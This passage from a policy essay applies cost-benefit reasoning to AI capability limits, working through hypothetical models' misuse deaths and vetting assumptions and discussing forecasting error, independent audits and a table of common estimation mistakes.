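The result for B is closer. If vetted access had the same effects on B, opening B to everyone would add 144 misuse deaths, avert 18 more deaths and bring $1.6 billion. The 126 net deaths would cost $1.64 billion. The $38 million difference is smaller than any plausible error in the estimates, and the vetting programme might cost that much to run. The regulator could reasonably leave this choice to the developer, provided B's defences were in place.

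Forecasters have a poor record of estimating such gains. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, examined 2,062 public investment projects and found that forecasts typically overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. Most of the error came from cost overruns. Benefits fell short of forecasts by 6% on average, but by 34% for railways and 58% for bus rapid transit. The data cover construction costs and first-year use, so they cannot show whether the projects were worth building.

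AI forecasts may be more or less accurate than these, but an error of this size could decide whether B passes the net-harm rule. If defenders averted 6% fewer deaths than expected, about 85 instead of 90, B would still pass. If they averted 34% fewer, about 59, net harm would be about 101 and B would fail.

A capability limit makes people give up gains, so the accuracy of past forecasts of what regulation would cost is also relevant. Harrington and colleagues found that agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 of the 28 rules they studied and underestimated only three. For rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, agencies consistently overestimated the cost per unit of reduction, apparently because firms found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen. Before the United States introduced permits for sulphur dioxide, industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton.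 By early 1999, permits sold for about $150.

A capability limit could encourage the same kind of invention if it set how far misuse must fall and let developers choose the method. Anthropic refined Fable 5's biology filters within two months, so an estimate of lost research made in launch week would have been far too high by August.

These findings are a reason to question the estimated benefits of a limit as well as its estimated costs. Harrington and colleagues attribute much of the error in total cost estimates to rules that achieved less than planned, partly because firms did not fully comply. The benefits of those rules may therefore also have been smaller than expected, and a capability limit could prevent less misuse than its designers hope. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites reviews by the research group Resources for the Future in which 10 of 22 rules or requirements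 had benefits at least 25% below the forecast. Regulators had underestimated the benefits of another six. An account should give a range for the harm that a limit prevents as well as for the gains it gives up.

### Records and outside review

The record should list each assumption with its source, its range and the value at which the verdict would change. For C with vetted access, the important assumption is that vetting removes 90% of the misuse. C would fail the gross-harm rule if vetting removed less than about 86%, and would fail the cap if vetting reduced the chance of the large attack by less than 90%. The record should also state which benefits the regulator considered when it set the threshold.

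Some of these assumptions can be tested within months. After half a year of vetted access, a developer knows how many applicants it turned away, how many accounts it suspended and how many hospitals use its tools. The regulator should set a date for this check at the start, because otherwise it may never happen. According to Harrington and colleagues, agencies had neither a legal duty nor an incentive to study the costs of their past rules, and the results could embarrass them. Independent researchers did most of the detailed studies.

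Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend independent audits of cost-benefit forecasts. For AI, an auditor needs information that no single organisation has. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about society's weak points. An auditor who sees only a company's files cannot judge how many attackers there are.

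Koessler and colleagues also suggest dividing the work so that nobody can steer the overall estimate. Separate assessors would estimate how much a model helps with each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. The same method would work for benefits. One team could estimate how many hospitals will adopt a defensive tool, and another how many attacks it will stop. Neither team would know what overall estimate the model needs to pass. The rules for the review have to mention benefits, because a reviewer could ignore benefits under Anthropic's current requirements.

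### Common errors

| Error | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a benefit twice | Averted deaths appear both in the reasons for the threshold and in the subtraction | Raise the benefit estimate by 10%; only one side of the comparison should change |
| Setting the whole model's benefits against one capability's harm | The gains match the company's total revenue or the total value to users | Ask which gains would disappear if the model refused only the restricted requests |
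| Letting the baseline rise with competitors' releases | Each new model adds little risk, but total harm keeps growing | Recalculate from a fixed date |
| Assuming that defences are in place | The account lists flaws found or fixes released, without installation dates | Count the machines updated before attackers had the capability |
| Relying on estimates from the party that profits | Every uncertain figure favours the same verdict | Have someone with no stake redo the figures that decide the verdict |

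Counting the whole model's benefits can cause the largest distortion. In the earlier illustration of what generative AI is worth to American consumers, doing so made a limit appear 200 times as costly.

Estimates from an interested party are harder to correct because the bias may be spread over many small judgments, and it is sometimes deliberate. Robert Moses, the official behind many of New York's public works between the 1920s and the 1960s, is said to have routinely underestimated costs to win quick approval, then multiplied them once construction began. Harrington and colleagues also cite a study of eight American cities where local officials grossly overestimated how many people would ride new railways. Federal subsidies favoured expensive projects, which gave the officials a reason to be optimistic.

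An AI developer may also be biased against release. A company that sells access to a closed model benefits if a regulator forbids its rivals' open models, so it has a motive to exaggerate the danger of open release.

Even honest estimates can mislead a company that uses them to choose between plans. If it estimates the net benefit of ten release plans and picks the highest, the winning plan is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. Harrington and colleagues describe this "winner's curse" as one reason government projects run over budget even when nobody has tried to deceive anyone. A reviewer can correct for it by estimating the winning plan's net benefit again from new data.
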